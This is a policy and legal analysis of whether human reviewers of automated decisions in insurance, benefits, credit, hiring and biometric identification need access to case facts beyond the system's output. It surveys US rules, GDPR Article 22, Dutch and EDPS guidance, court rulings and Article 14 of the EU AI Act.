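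In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare explained how its rules apply to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but it may not end that care based on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient's condition. A reassessment goes further than rereading the file because it can produce facts that neither the software nor the file contained.

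### The FDA's test for clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images, including the mammography systems in the radiology studies, cannot qualify.

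In guidance finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA says developers should describe the software's purpose and intended patients, the data it needs, how it reaches a recommendation, and the evidence and testing behind it. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected values.

The 2026 revision relaxed a different part of the policy, under which the FDA had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules on that ground if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A professional who sees only one recommendation has no alternatives on the screen that might prompt them to reconsider it, so being able to review its basis becomes more important.

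In this guidance, "basis" covers both the reasons for the software's output and some facts about the patient, with more emphasis on the reasons. The facts about the patient may all come through the software, and the FDA does not ask developers to supply a separate source.

Explaining the software's reasons makes sense for a treating doctor, who already has independent access to the facts and is missing only those reasons. Suppose a program recommends halving a drug dose because a blood test shows poor kidney function. The doctor can check the rule against a published guideline, look up the test result, ask about the patient's symptoms and order another test. An insurance reviewer who has never met the patient lacks this access. The reviewer could learn from the same explanation which rule the program applied, but not whether the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples.

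The phrase "independently review the basis" would be inadequate in rules for insurers, benefits offices or banks unless lawmakers added a right to the records. The FDA recognises that reviewers also need time, and it generally keeps software for urgent decisions under device regulation because a professional may be unable to review the basis before acting.

### California's definition of human involvement

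California's privacy regulations approach the question from another direction. They impose duties on businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about such matters as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

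- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision";
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. These include telling people about the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

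When an employer uses software to score job applicants, a manager who sees only "34 out of 100" and clicks "reject" fails the second condition if the application contains anything relevant, as it nearly always will. Adding an explanation such as "main factor: short employment history" does not fix this. The manager still has to look at the application, which might show that a two-year gap was military service.

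This test comes closer than the FDA's to requiring case facts, because the reviewer must analyze both the output and other relevant information. It also applies to any technology that fits the definition, however simple. But the regulations do not specify whether a reviewer must seek information the business does not yet have. If the applicant's former employer supplied a wrong date, the manager could study the whole file and still repeat the error.

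The duties on automated decisions don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions in the definition. This gives businesses a reason to conduct real reviews, but also a reason to describe a quick glance as analysis. A record of what each reviewer opened would help a regulator tell the two apart. The regulations will probably have little effect on cases like PxDx, because California's privacy statute exempts much of the medical information that health privacy laws already cover.

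### Would reading the file cancel the savings?

Insurers have a serious objection to requiring doctors to review every denial manually, because they would have to hire many more doctors. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing some claims costs more than paying them. Usually a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, and former executives put the cost of processing a denial at up to a few hundred dollars. Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unneeded care, and Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans.

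In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then, it had paid for every such test without looking at the file. It added the test after estimating that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

The table compares four ways of handling those 17,800 claims, using assumptions invented for illustration. They are that one denial in five is wrong, that either kind of review would find every wrong denial, that a short check costs $15 (five minutes of a doctor's time at $180 an hour), and that a full review costs $200.

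| Policy | Cost of review | Wrong denials | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim unread | None | 0 | None |
| Deny every claim unread | Almost none | 3,560 | $2.4 million |
| Check each file for five minutes | $0.27 million | 0 | $1.65 million |
| Review each file in full | $3.56 million | 0 | Loss of $1.64 million |

The objection is right about full review, which would cost more than the tests. But a short check of the relevant page would preserve about two thirds of the saving if the insurer could get that page cheaply. In practice, a five-minute check would miss some errors, and requesting records takes up time in the physician's office. Often it would be enough to ask the physician why they ordered the test. Cigna gets similar information by offering to accept a corrected code, but only after a denial and only if somebody pursues it.

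Denying every claim unread looks best in the last column because the insurer's accounts leave out the cost of the 3,560 wrong denials, which falls on patients or their doctors. An insurer that cannot afford to read a file can pay the claim instead of denying it, as Cigna did before 2014.

A common proposal is to let software approve claims automatically and have people review only the denials. SB 1120 and the Texas law allow this because they restrict adverse decisions, not approvals. It also takes much less labour than reviewing every claim. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that PxDx did not pay automatically, the system handled about five million claims in those two months. At five minutes per claim, reviewing all of them would take more than 400,000 hours, while reviewing only the denials would take 25,000, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

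Cigna says PxDx pays claims automatically when the codes match and sends them to a medical director for review when they don't. Automatic approval frees the time needed to review denials carefully, but the insurer still has to use it for that. Wrong approvals go unnoticed unless somebody checks a sample. Sheyner, a California journalist, quotes a report warning that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp recommendations even where the software only approves requests.

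The approach suits insurance because a wrong approval usually costs money, while a wrong denial can harm a patient. It would not suit child-welfare screening, where automatically closing a report could leave a child in danger.

Insurers can also vary the depth of review with the stakes. A simple rule is to read the file when the chance that the denial is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong denial would do, is greater than the cost of reading. For van Terheyden's $350 test, a $15 check is worthwhile if more than about 4% of such denials are wrong, while a $200 review is worthwhile only above 57%. For a $20,000 operation, the $200 review is worthwhile if more than 1% of denials are wrong, even before counting any harm to the patient's health.

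Cigna uses PxDx only for cheap procedures and only after treatment, which is a reasonable form of triage. But cost per claim is an incomplete measure of stakes. A $350 bill can be a serious burden for a patient with little money, and a faulty entry on the list can produce thousands of wrong denials. The rule also requires an estimate of p. An insurer that expects 95% of patients not to appeal cannot get that estimate from appeals alone, so it has to read some of the files before it can tell how many are safe to skip.

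## European data protection law: the duty to consider all the relevant data

California's SB 1120 lists what a doctor must consider before an insurer refuses care. EU data protection law addresses the same problem indirectly, by restricting decisions that a computer makes alone. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what a person must do and know for a decision to fall outside that restriction.

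### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, allowed by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

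In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion for the Dutch government, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A benefits office that stops payments because of a flag therefore breaks the law unless an exception applies or a person takes a real part in the decision. A decision with a token reviewer still counts as automated, because otherwise any office could escape the prohibition by paying somebody to sign, as Cigna's doctors did with batches of 50 denials.

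The prohibition does not cover every flag. According to the same opinion, a request for more information or a routine, foreseeable check does not normally affect a person significantly. An unannounced home visit prompted only by an automated selection is more serious, and so is passing a list of supposed risk cases to other authorities.

### What the European guidelines ask of a reviewer

The main European guidelines on Article 22 date from October 2017 and were revised in February 2018. The EU's national data protection authorities wrote them together, and their current joint body, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed them. Under the guidelines, an organisation must make sure that human oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A separate passage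 covers people who ask for a review after an automated decision, and in those cases the reviewer should also assess any additional information the person provides.

This test covers all data relevant to the decision, whether or not the system used it. A benefits reviewer who reads only the claimant's line in the wage register has not considered all the relevant data if the file also contains a letter from the employer.

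A duty to consider all the relevant data is weak on its own, because a reviewer can consider only what somebody has collected. Dutch administrative law partly closes this gap by requiring public bodies to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts before they decide. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applies this duty to automated decisions too. Public bodies must also take account of relevant information they already hold, including information that helps the citizen. If the system might be unable to process such information, the regulator expects that staff will need to assess the case by hand. Dutch administrative law does not impose such a general duty on private lenders or employers.

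The guidelines are not binding. Courts can depart from them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the GDPR means. To fine a company, a regulator would have to show a breach of Article 22 itself. The guidelines also use weaker wording for considering relevant data ("should") than for meaningful oversight ("must"). But the authorities that wrote them also enforce the law. A company whose reviewers never open a file would have to persuade a regulator, and perhaps a judge, that their involvement was real.

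### From knowing the algorithm to knowing the case

The Dutch authority's position shifted within a year. The authority wrote in its October 2024 opinion that a person who intervenes must be able to judge whether the system was right to select a particular case, and concluded that the official must know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision.

Knowing why a system selected a case helps an official, but it is not enough to judge the case. In an Amsterdam tax dispute decided in 2023, the system had selected a return because the tax office had corrected an earlier one and because the taxpayer had claimed a deduction for medical and transport costs that was large relative to income. An official who knows both reasons understands the selection, but still needs invoices and payment records to establish whether the taxpayer had those costs.

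In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), put the facts of the case first. It was writing to the Dutch tax administration, and set out three conditions for meaningful intervention:

1. The employee can obtain all the data relevant to the decision, including any additional information the person can provide, and can take individual circumstances into account.
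2. The employee is competent to decide, which includes a broad understanding of how the system selects cases.
3. The employee can go against the algorithm, does so when necessary, and does not accept its output too quickly.

The authority says that if the first condition is not met, the assessment "possibly" lacks sufficient meaning. The word "possibly" allows for simple cases in which the system's data contains everything that matters, but it also makes the condition harder to enforce than an absolute requirement.

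The letter shows how much work such a test can create. The tax administration had more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for more than three quarters of them and none for nearly 15%. The authority did not accept the reported involvement as proof of meaningful review. It asked the administration to provide a plan by 1 December 2025 for checking, among other things, whether the involvement was meaningful.

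Some selection rules compare a tax return with information from employers or banks. The authority considers such rules normally justifiable because they test the return against outside data. That data may be wrong, so the official who reviews the result needs other information as well.

### The Dutch tool and its examples

The three conditions draw on a practical tool that the authority published in July 2025. Its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), contains questions for the people who design human review and for the "assessors" who carry it out. One question is "Do assessors have more information at their disposal than the algorithm?" If not, the organisation should ask whether they can get it. Other questions cover whether assessors have access to the data the algorithm used, and whether they can disregard, complement or correct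 it.

These questions come close to a test for independent access. The draft's examples also show that the facts needed depend on the error. The last column of the table uses the six levels of access from the start of this report.

| Example in the draft | What misleads the algorithm | What would expose the error | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud | An exceptionally high number | The amount as typed, then the original document | 3 and 4 |
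| An address field is empty | Missing data | The fact that the person's address is protected | 5 |
| A warehouse employee clocks in late | A later start than colleagues | A dental appointment that day | 5 |

A reviewer may suspect the misplaced comma without further records, because a monthly wage of €185,000 is implausible for a cleaner. The reviewer still needs the original document to find out whether the wage was €1,850 or something else. The late arrival is harder to question, because employees sometimes arrive late for no good reason. According to the draft, the assessor might quickly notice the dental appointment, but that assumes the assessor can see a diary or ask the employee. With only the clock data and an accurate explanation ("arrived 90 minutes after the team average"), the reviewer would have no reason to doubt the flag.

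In another example, a delivery service receives a complaint about a driver. The algorithm uses the customer's rating to decide whether to investigate, while a person reads the text to see whether the complaint is specific and serious. The person can therefore consider more information than the algorithm without needing another document, because the algorithm ignores the text of the complaint.

Access to the facts is also useless if the reviewer can't act on them. The draft describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to make changes in the system.

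The authority does not assume that more information always leads to better decisions, and warns that too much data can overwhelm people. It also warns that reviewers have biases of their own, and that avoiding these can sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm. A request for information can be unpleasant or have a serious effect on the person. The draft therefore recommends training reviewers to recognise when further enquiries are useful and what alternatives exist to contacting the person. These warnings fit the evidence on bail judges, many of whom gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address.

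### What changed after the consultation

*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of responses to its consultation, reports that some respondents asked for a discussion of the "what you see is all there is" problem. People concentrate on the information in front of them and overlook what is missing, which can lead them to hasty conclusions. For example, a reviewer who has never seen a bank statement in a fraud file may not realise that one could settle the case. Respondents also wanted interfaces to let reviewers access the data and correct or delete it, and several asked what legal status the document under consultation would have.

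The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, reports that assessors should consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs and have adequate AI literacy, which several respondents had raised. The final version keeps the draft's four themes of people, technology and design, process, and governance.

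*Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) presents the guidance as practical help and education for organisations, although the database entry describes it as if it imposed duties. The guidance leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly, so an organisation cannot prove compliance by answering every question in the tool. But the August letter shows that the authority relies on the same ideas when it supervises a particular organisation, which gives them more practical weight than their status suggests.

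### The EDPS: information about the system

The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which adapts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, also counts access to information among the conditions for effective oversight, but develops the idea differently. It states that the operator should have the relevant information to understand and evaluate the system's decisions. It then lists two technical measures, explainable decisions and a clear, intuitive interface.

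A reviewer needs information about the system to understand a decision, and usually needs the case facts as well to evaluate it. The EDPS warns that explanations may not reveal when a system faces a situation it cannot handle, but it proposes no separate measure to give the reviewer the case file or another source.

The EDPS's own example of Robodebt shows why that matters. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used this system to compare the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records and send out debt notices. The EDPS uses the case to illustrate bad incentives, because managers wanted staff to process many notices and many employees did so without a proper review. It adds that staff in theory had the power and understanding to overrule the system.

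Even with more time and better incentives, reviewers would still have needed the right records. Robodebt often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although welfare payments depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. A student might earn 13,000 Australian dollars between January and June, then claim benefits from July to December and correctly report no income. Averaging would assign the student $500 in every fortnight, including those with no work. The tax record would be correct, and so would an explanation that the student reported less than the average. A reviewer who knew about the averaging would have good reason to distrust the result, but would need payslips to work out whether the student owed anything.

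The checklist that the EDPS published in May 2026, which also covers planted errors and the sampling of past decisions, includes four items on what a reviewer sees:

- plain-language summaries of the system's logic, or of the reasoning for each decision;
- evidence that every decision is traceable to its underlying grounds and justification;
- confidence scores beside the outputs;
- an interface that masks sensitive data not strictly necessary for the review.

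Of the four items, traceability comes closest to covering case facts. If "underlying grounds" includes the payroll return behind a flag, a reviewer could trace the output to the evidence. But an institution could also satisfy this item by logging the rules and inputs the system used. None of the four items requires a source the system did not have.

The checklist also recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with serious effects. A second reviewer can catch the first one's carelessness or prejudice, but not a false register entry if both see the same screen. The TechDispatch does not narrow what the European guidelines say about relevant data, because the EDPS does not present it as legal interpretation.

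### What courts have required so far

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because employees in a specialist team had examined the cases by hand. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. It also noted that nobody had given the drivers a hearing.

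A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. The missing conversation also matters for access to the facts, because a driver accused of faking trips may have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty phone or a blocked road, that Uber's data does not contain. The court treated the lack of a hearing as a sign that the review had little substance, though it did not require reviewers to speak to the person in every case.

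In a parallel ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court considered automated decisions that affected drivers' work and income. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses the two companies' cases to explain when an effect is significant. Repeated decisions had a more significant effect because each had financial consequences for the driver. An accusation of fraud could lead to a report to the taxi regulator or the loss of a licence.

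In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to a company that did not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about its data on her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, an insufficient score almost always led to refusal.

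The judgment in C-634/21 prevents a bank and a credit agency from each assigning responsibility to the other, but it does not specify what a loan officer must read. Neither agreement rates nor override counts can show whether a bank's review is real, because officers who read payslips and bank statements may follow an accurate score as often as officers who see only the score.

Human review has a more explicit role in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which the Court decided in June 2022. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the rules under which governments screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. Computers compare the data with police databases and predetermined criteria, and EU law requires staff to review each match by non-automated means before passing it on.

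The Court cited figures for 2018 and 2019 that show why. That review found the match wrong for at least five out of six people the automated processing had identified. This count depends on the reviewers' own judgment, so it is not a measured error rate, but it shows that reviewers can reject most of a system's outputs when their job is to establish whether each match is right.

The Court also required clear rules for these reviews, with objective criteria for staff to check whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated processing discriminates. Staff may not pass on the result if nothing in it supports a reasonable suspicion. The Court rejected self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria without human review, partly because staff and passengers might be unable to find out why the system produced a match.

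The same judgment also limits access by allowing governments to compare passenger data only with databases on people or objects that authorities are looking for or have issued an alert about. A reviewer can have a duty to check each match thoroughly without having a right to search all the information the state holds about the passenger.

### Giving the affected person a chance to supply facts

A February 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice (C-203/22) concerns explanations for the affected person rather than the reviewer. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might, for example, explain how different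 personal data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation can be more useful to the customer than to a reviewer. If the credit agency says that an unpaid bill from 2022 lowered the score, a reviewer without the payment records can't tell whether the customer paid it, but the customer can look for the receipt. An explanation can thus bring new facts into the case if it reaches someone with independent access to them and the reviewer considers what that person sends.

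Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines in April 2026 on the content, timing and presentation of explanations. Timing matters for review because an explanation that arrives after the office has stopped someone's income may help with an appeal, but by then the first reviewer has already decided without the person's evidence.

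### The United Kingdom's version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make more automated decisions, as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not list the records a person must see.

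The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already gone further in its guidance on AI and data protection. It expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of additional factors. Considering all the available input data requires at least the third level of access, and taking account of additional factors suggests looking beyond the system's data. As in the EU, this is guidance on how to apply the law, and the word "available" again leaves open whether anyone must obtain a missing document.

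### Does wider access conflict with privacy?

Giving reviewers more evidence exposes private information to more people. A bank statement, for example, can reveal a person's illness, religion, debts or political donations. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so an office cannot collect data merely because it might prove useful.

But the data minimisation principle also requires data to be "adequate", and a separate principle requires it to be accurate. An office that accuses someone of fraud on the basis of one register entry may have too little data for its purpose. Minimisation is therefore a reason to choose evidence carefully, and it does not justify leaving the reviewer with only a score.

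Suppose the system has flagged wages for March to May, and the claimant's account has 60 transactions a month, four of them incoming. A full year's statement would show the reviewer 720 transactions, but only 12 of them are incoming payments from the disputed months. The reviewer could use those 12 to check whether the wages had arrived, even if the claimant hid all the spending. The wages might have gone to another account, but a full year's statement for this one would not rule that out either.

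If the benefits reviewer accepts the flag without the check, the investigators will probably ask for bank records anyway. Checking 12 lines at the start could therefore spare a wrongly flagged claimant a much more intrusive enquiry later. The loss of privacy is harder to justify where a wrong output has little effect, for example where it only triggers a reminder letter.

Offices can limit the exposure further in three ways, each with a weakness.

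**Role-based access** lets only the reviewer assigned to a case open its records, and only while the case is active. The system logs each document they open. A log cannot stop a reviewer from misusing what they read, but it makes misuse easier to discover. It can also provide evidence that the review was real, which Uber could not show.

Masking hides details the reviewer does not need, as the EDPS checklist recommends. But somebody has to decide in advance which details are unnecessary, and may hide something relevant. If an employer hides all medical information, the manager reviewing the late arrival will not see the dental appointment. It would be better to show "approved absence until 10:30" without the reason. Similarly, a reviewer can learn that an address is protected without seeing it.

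**Access on request** keeps sensitive records closed until the reviewer gives a reason for opening them. This suits rare or intimate information, but the maze experiments suggest that every extra step makes checking less likely. Records that often settle a case should open along with the flag, and requests should be quick enough to fit into a normal working day.

Asking the affected person avoids searching their records without their knowledge, but it gives them more work. Robodebt required many people to find payslips from years earlier to disprove debts they did not owe. A reviewer should first use what the office already holds, then ask a narrow question. The reviewer should not treat silence as proof, because a missing answer may have an innocent reason, as the empty address field did.

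Privacy rules can help keep a source independent. The GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, so an office that obtains a bank statement to check one flag cannot freely feed it into the system that selects future cases. Bank statements therefore remain a separate check on that system.

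## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: whether its wording requires access to case facts

Under the GDPR, whether a person really took part in a decision depends partly on what that person considered. The AI Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of product design. Article 14 does not list the records that reviewers must be able to see, so whether it requires access to case facts depends on a few general words, especially "effectively".

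### What each paragraph requires a reviewer to know

*Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, contains the wording as of 27 July 2026. Amendments that took effect that day postponed the date from which Article 14 applies but did not change its text.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. One such risk is that a benefits system flags a claimant because an employer entered the wrong identity number, which can happen even when the system meets every accuracy requirement.

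Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button that cancels a flag, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check of certain flags. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable reviewers to do.

| Point in paragraph 4 | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the reviewer needs to know |
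|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, detect anomalies and unexpected performance | How the system works and where it tends to fail |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Their own tendency to rely on outputs |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | What a score or category means |
| (d) | Decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse the output | Not specified |
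| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | How to do so |

None of the five points mentions the facts of the case. Point (d) comes closest because it concerns individual decisions, but it gives the reviewer a power without specifying the grounds for using it. A benefits reviewer who sees only the flag and its explanation can have full power to reject flags without knowing which ones to reject.

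Point (a) does not seem to fill the gap, although a wrong flag could count as an anomaly. When the wage register contains another person's wages, the system has worked as designed, and someone monitoring its operation would see that it read the entry correctly and applied the usual rule.

Sterz and colleagues compare paragraph 4 with their own conditions for effective oversight, matching points (a) and (c) to the overseer's knowledge and points (d) and (e) to the ability to act. They call the paragraph "a loose collection of items" because it lists something as concrete as a stop button alongside understanding a system's limitations, which could mean many things. They also criticize it for leaving out the system's input, and that criticism applies even more to evidence the system never had.

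All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could use this phrase to argue that reviewers need no records to check a refused €200 overdraft, but a claimant who has lost their income could also use it to argue that a review without records was inappropriate.

### Paragraph 5: two people for each biometric match

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which appear in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. These systems identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. They do not include passport gates that only confirm a claimed identity. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

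The two-person verification rule in Article 14(5) is the only part of Article 14 that requires anyone to check an individual output, and it does not specify what they should check it against. It could mean that two people compare the same pair of photographs without consulting each other, or that one compares the photographs while the other finds out where the person was at the time. The wording better supports the first, weaker reading, because "separately" describes how the two people work and the text does not mention a second source.

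Recital 73 also supports the weaker interpretation. Recitals explain a law's purpose, and courts use them to interpret it, but they do not create duties. Under recital 73, the two people can belong to the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. The recital adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Checking an alibi can take days, so lawmakers probably did not have such checks in mind.

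VDE, a German technology association, describes the rule as requiring two people to "independently verify" an identification. How much the second check helps depends on whether both people make the same mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches, and an examiner who compares the photographs wrongly confirms 30% of them. If two examiners made unrelated mistakes, both would confirm 90. But the same lookalikes are likely to mislead both people, as with line-ups held after a face search. In the worst case, both would confirm the same 300. If the second person instead checked phone location data that wrongly pointed to 2% of innocent people, only about six false matches would remain, provided the errors in the two sources were unrelated. The figures are invented, but they show how checking a second source can remove many more errors than having a second person compare the same photographs.

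In the Robert Williams case, a second analyst agreed with the first, and neither knew where Williams had been during the theft. A check like theirs might satisfy paragraph 5 if each analyst compared the photographs separately.

Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption can therefore cover uses where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, but it does not cover a casino that uses facial recognition to spot banned gamblers.

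Police who search recorded footage must also comply with Article 26(10), which bars them from making a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output. This comes closer to requiring other evidence than Article 14(5) does, but like Indiana's rule on line-ups, it does not specify whether an officer's own comparison of two photographs counts as other evidence. Detroit's directive is clearer because it lists the kinds of evidence that police can use to support an arrest.

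### What the surrounding provisions add

Most of the information the Act guarantees to reviewers comes from the system or its provider. Recital 73 calls for the system to include mechanisms that guide and inform reviewers in deciding whether, when and how to intervene. Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions for use must cover the system's limitations, the oversight measures and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data.

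Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically in logs. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that these logs make monitoring easier by letting people trace how a system has functioned. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. An auditor could find the photograph and the names of both reviewers, but the Act does not require the logs to include any other evidence the reviewers consulted. It sets no comparable minimum for other high-risk systems, so a benefits system's log might not preserve the register entry behind a flag.

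Article 26 separately requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to choose competent, trained reviewers with the authority to oversee the system. Deployers must also give these reviewers the "necessary support", which the Act does not define. It could mean a helpdesk, enough time for each case or permission to open payroll records.

A deployer must make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty concerns the data's general suitability and does not clearly require anyone to check a particular person's entry. It also does not cover data outside the deployer's control. A benefits office, for example, may control the declared incomes that its staff type in, but not the wages that employers report to a national register.

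Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like explanations under the GDPR, it may bring new facts into the case, but it comes after the decision, and Article 86 does not require the deployer to reconsider.

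The clearest reference to evidence about an individual is in Article 5(1)(d), which bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity. Police who have a fingerprint from the scene may therefore use software to help them assess a suspect. The facts must exist before the system contributes, so the system's explanation cannot supply them.

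### The argument that Article 14 creates no duty

Article 14, on its simplest reading, requires reviewers only to understand the system. Lawmakers referred to verifiable facts in Article 5(1)(d) but not in Article 14, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. They could also have copied from the existing European guidelines on the GDPR, under which reviewers should consider all the relevant data.

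Article 14 also binds providers, who usually do not hold the case files. A company that sells one scoring system to 40 banks cannot open the applicants' bank statements, and privacy law may prevent the banks from sharing them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) attributes the focus on providers to EU product safety law. Giving deployers more responsibility for oversight was discussed during the negotiations, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this.

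Not every kind of oversight involves reviewing cases. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises the legal scholar Melanie Fink's point that the human involved may be an engineer during training, a civil servant reviewing individual outputs or someone who can press stop. A technician monitoring a power grid, for example, has no case file to review. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not define what people have to oversee, and they attribute this to its principle that oversight should fit each system's risks and context.

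Some errors are visible only across many cases. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which the provider considers recommendations fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. A reviewer could read one woman's application closely and find no sign of this. To detect the pattern, the reviewer needs statistics on the system's outputs, and must then judge whether the difference is unfair.

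Another objection concerns legal certainty. Breaches of the oversight requirements can lead to substantial fines, so companies need to know in advance what the law requires. A provider could reasonably object to a fine for withholding something that Article 14 does not mention.

These arguments are strong against a duty that would apply to every high-risk system, but less convincing when the provider relies on a person to catch errors in individual decisions. The fact that technicians oversee power grids without case files does not show that benefits staff can do without them when the system's instructions require staff to review every flag.

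### The argument for an implied duty

The case for an implied duty to provide access to case facts begins with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. Sterz and colleagues interpret it as a minimum threshold that the oversight measures must reach, and paragraph 4 as giving only some indications of how to reach it. If a reviewer must find wrong flags, and most of them look exactly like correct ones on the screen, a system that shows only the output and explanation falls below that threshold.

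Laux and Ruschemeier make a similar argument about automation bias. A provider might claim that warning reviewers about over-reliance satisfies point (b), whether or not the warning has any effect. They reject this because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that standard would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measure worked. Although they do not extend this reasoning to point (d), it can apply there too, since a power to override achieves little if reviewers cannot tell when to use it.

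In the airline passenger case (C-817/19), the Court of Justice read detailed requirements into a short rule on human review. The comparison with Article 14 is limited because the law in that case explicitly required an individual review of each match, while Article 14 does so only for biometric identification.

A duty of access would also be easier to enforce than a duty to prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely proves bias, and that experts might have to infer it from training materials or the time stamps on decisions. An inspector could test access by logging in with a reviewer's account and trying to open the records behind ten flags.

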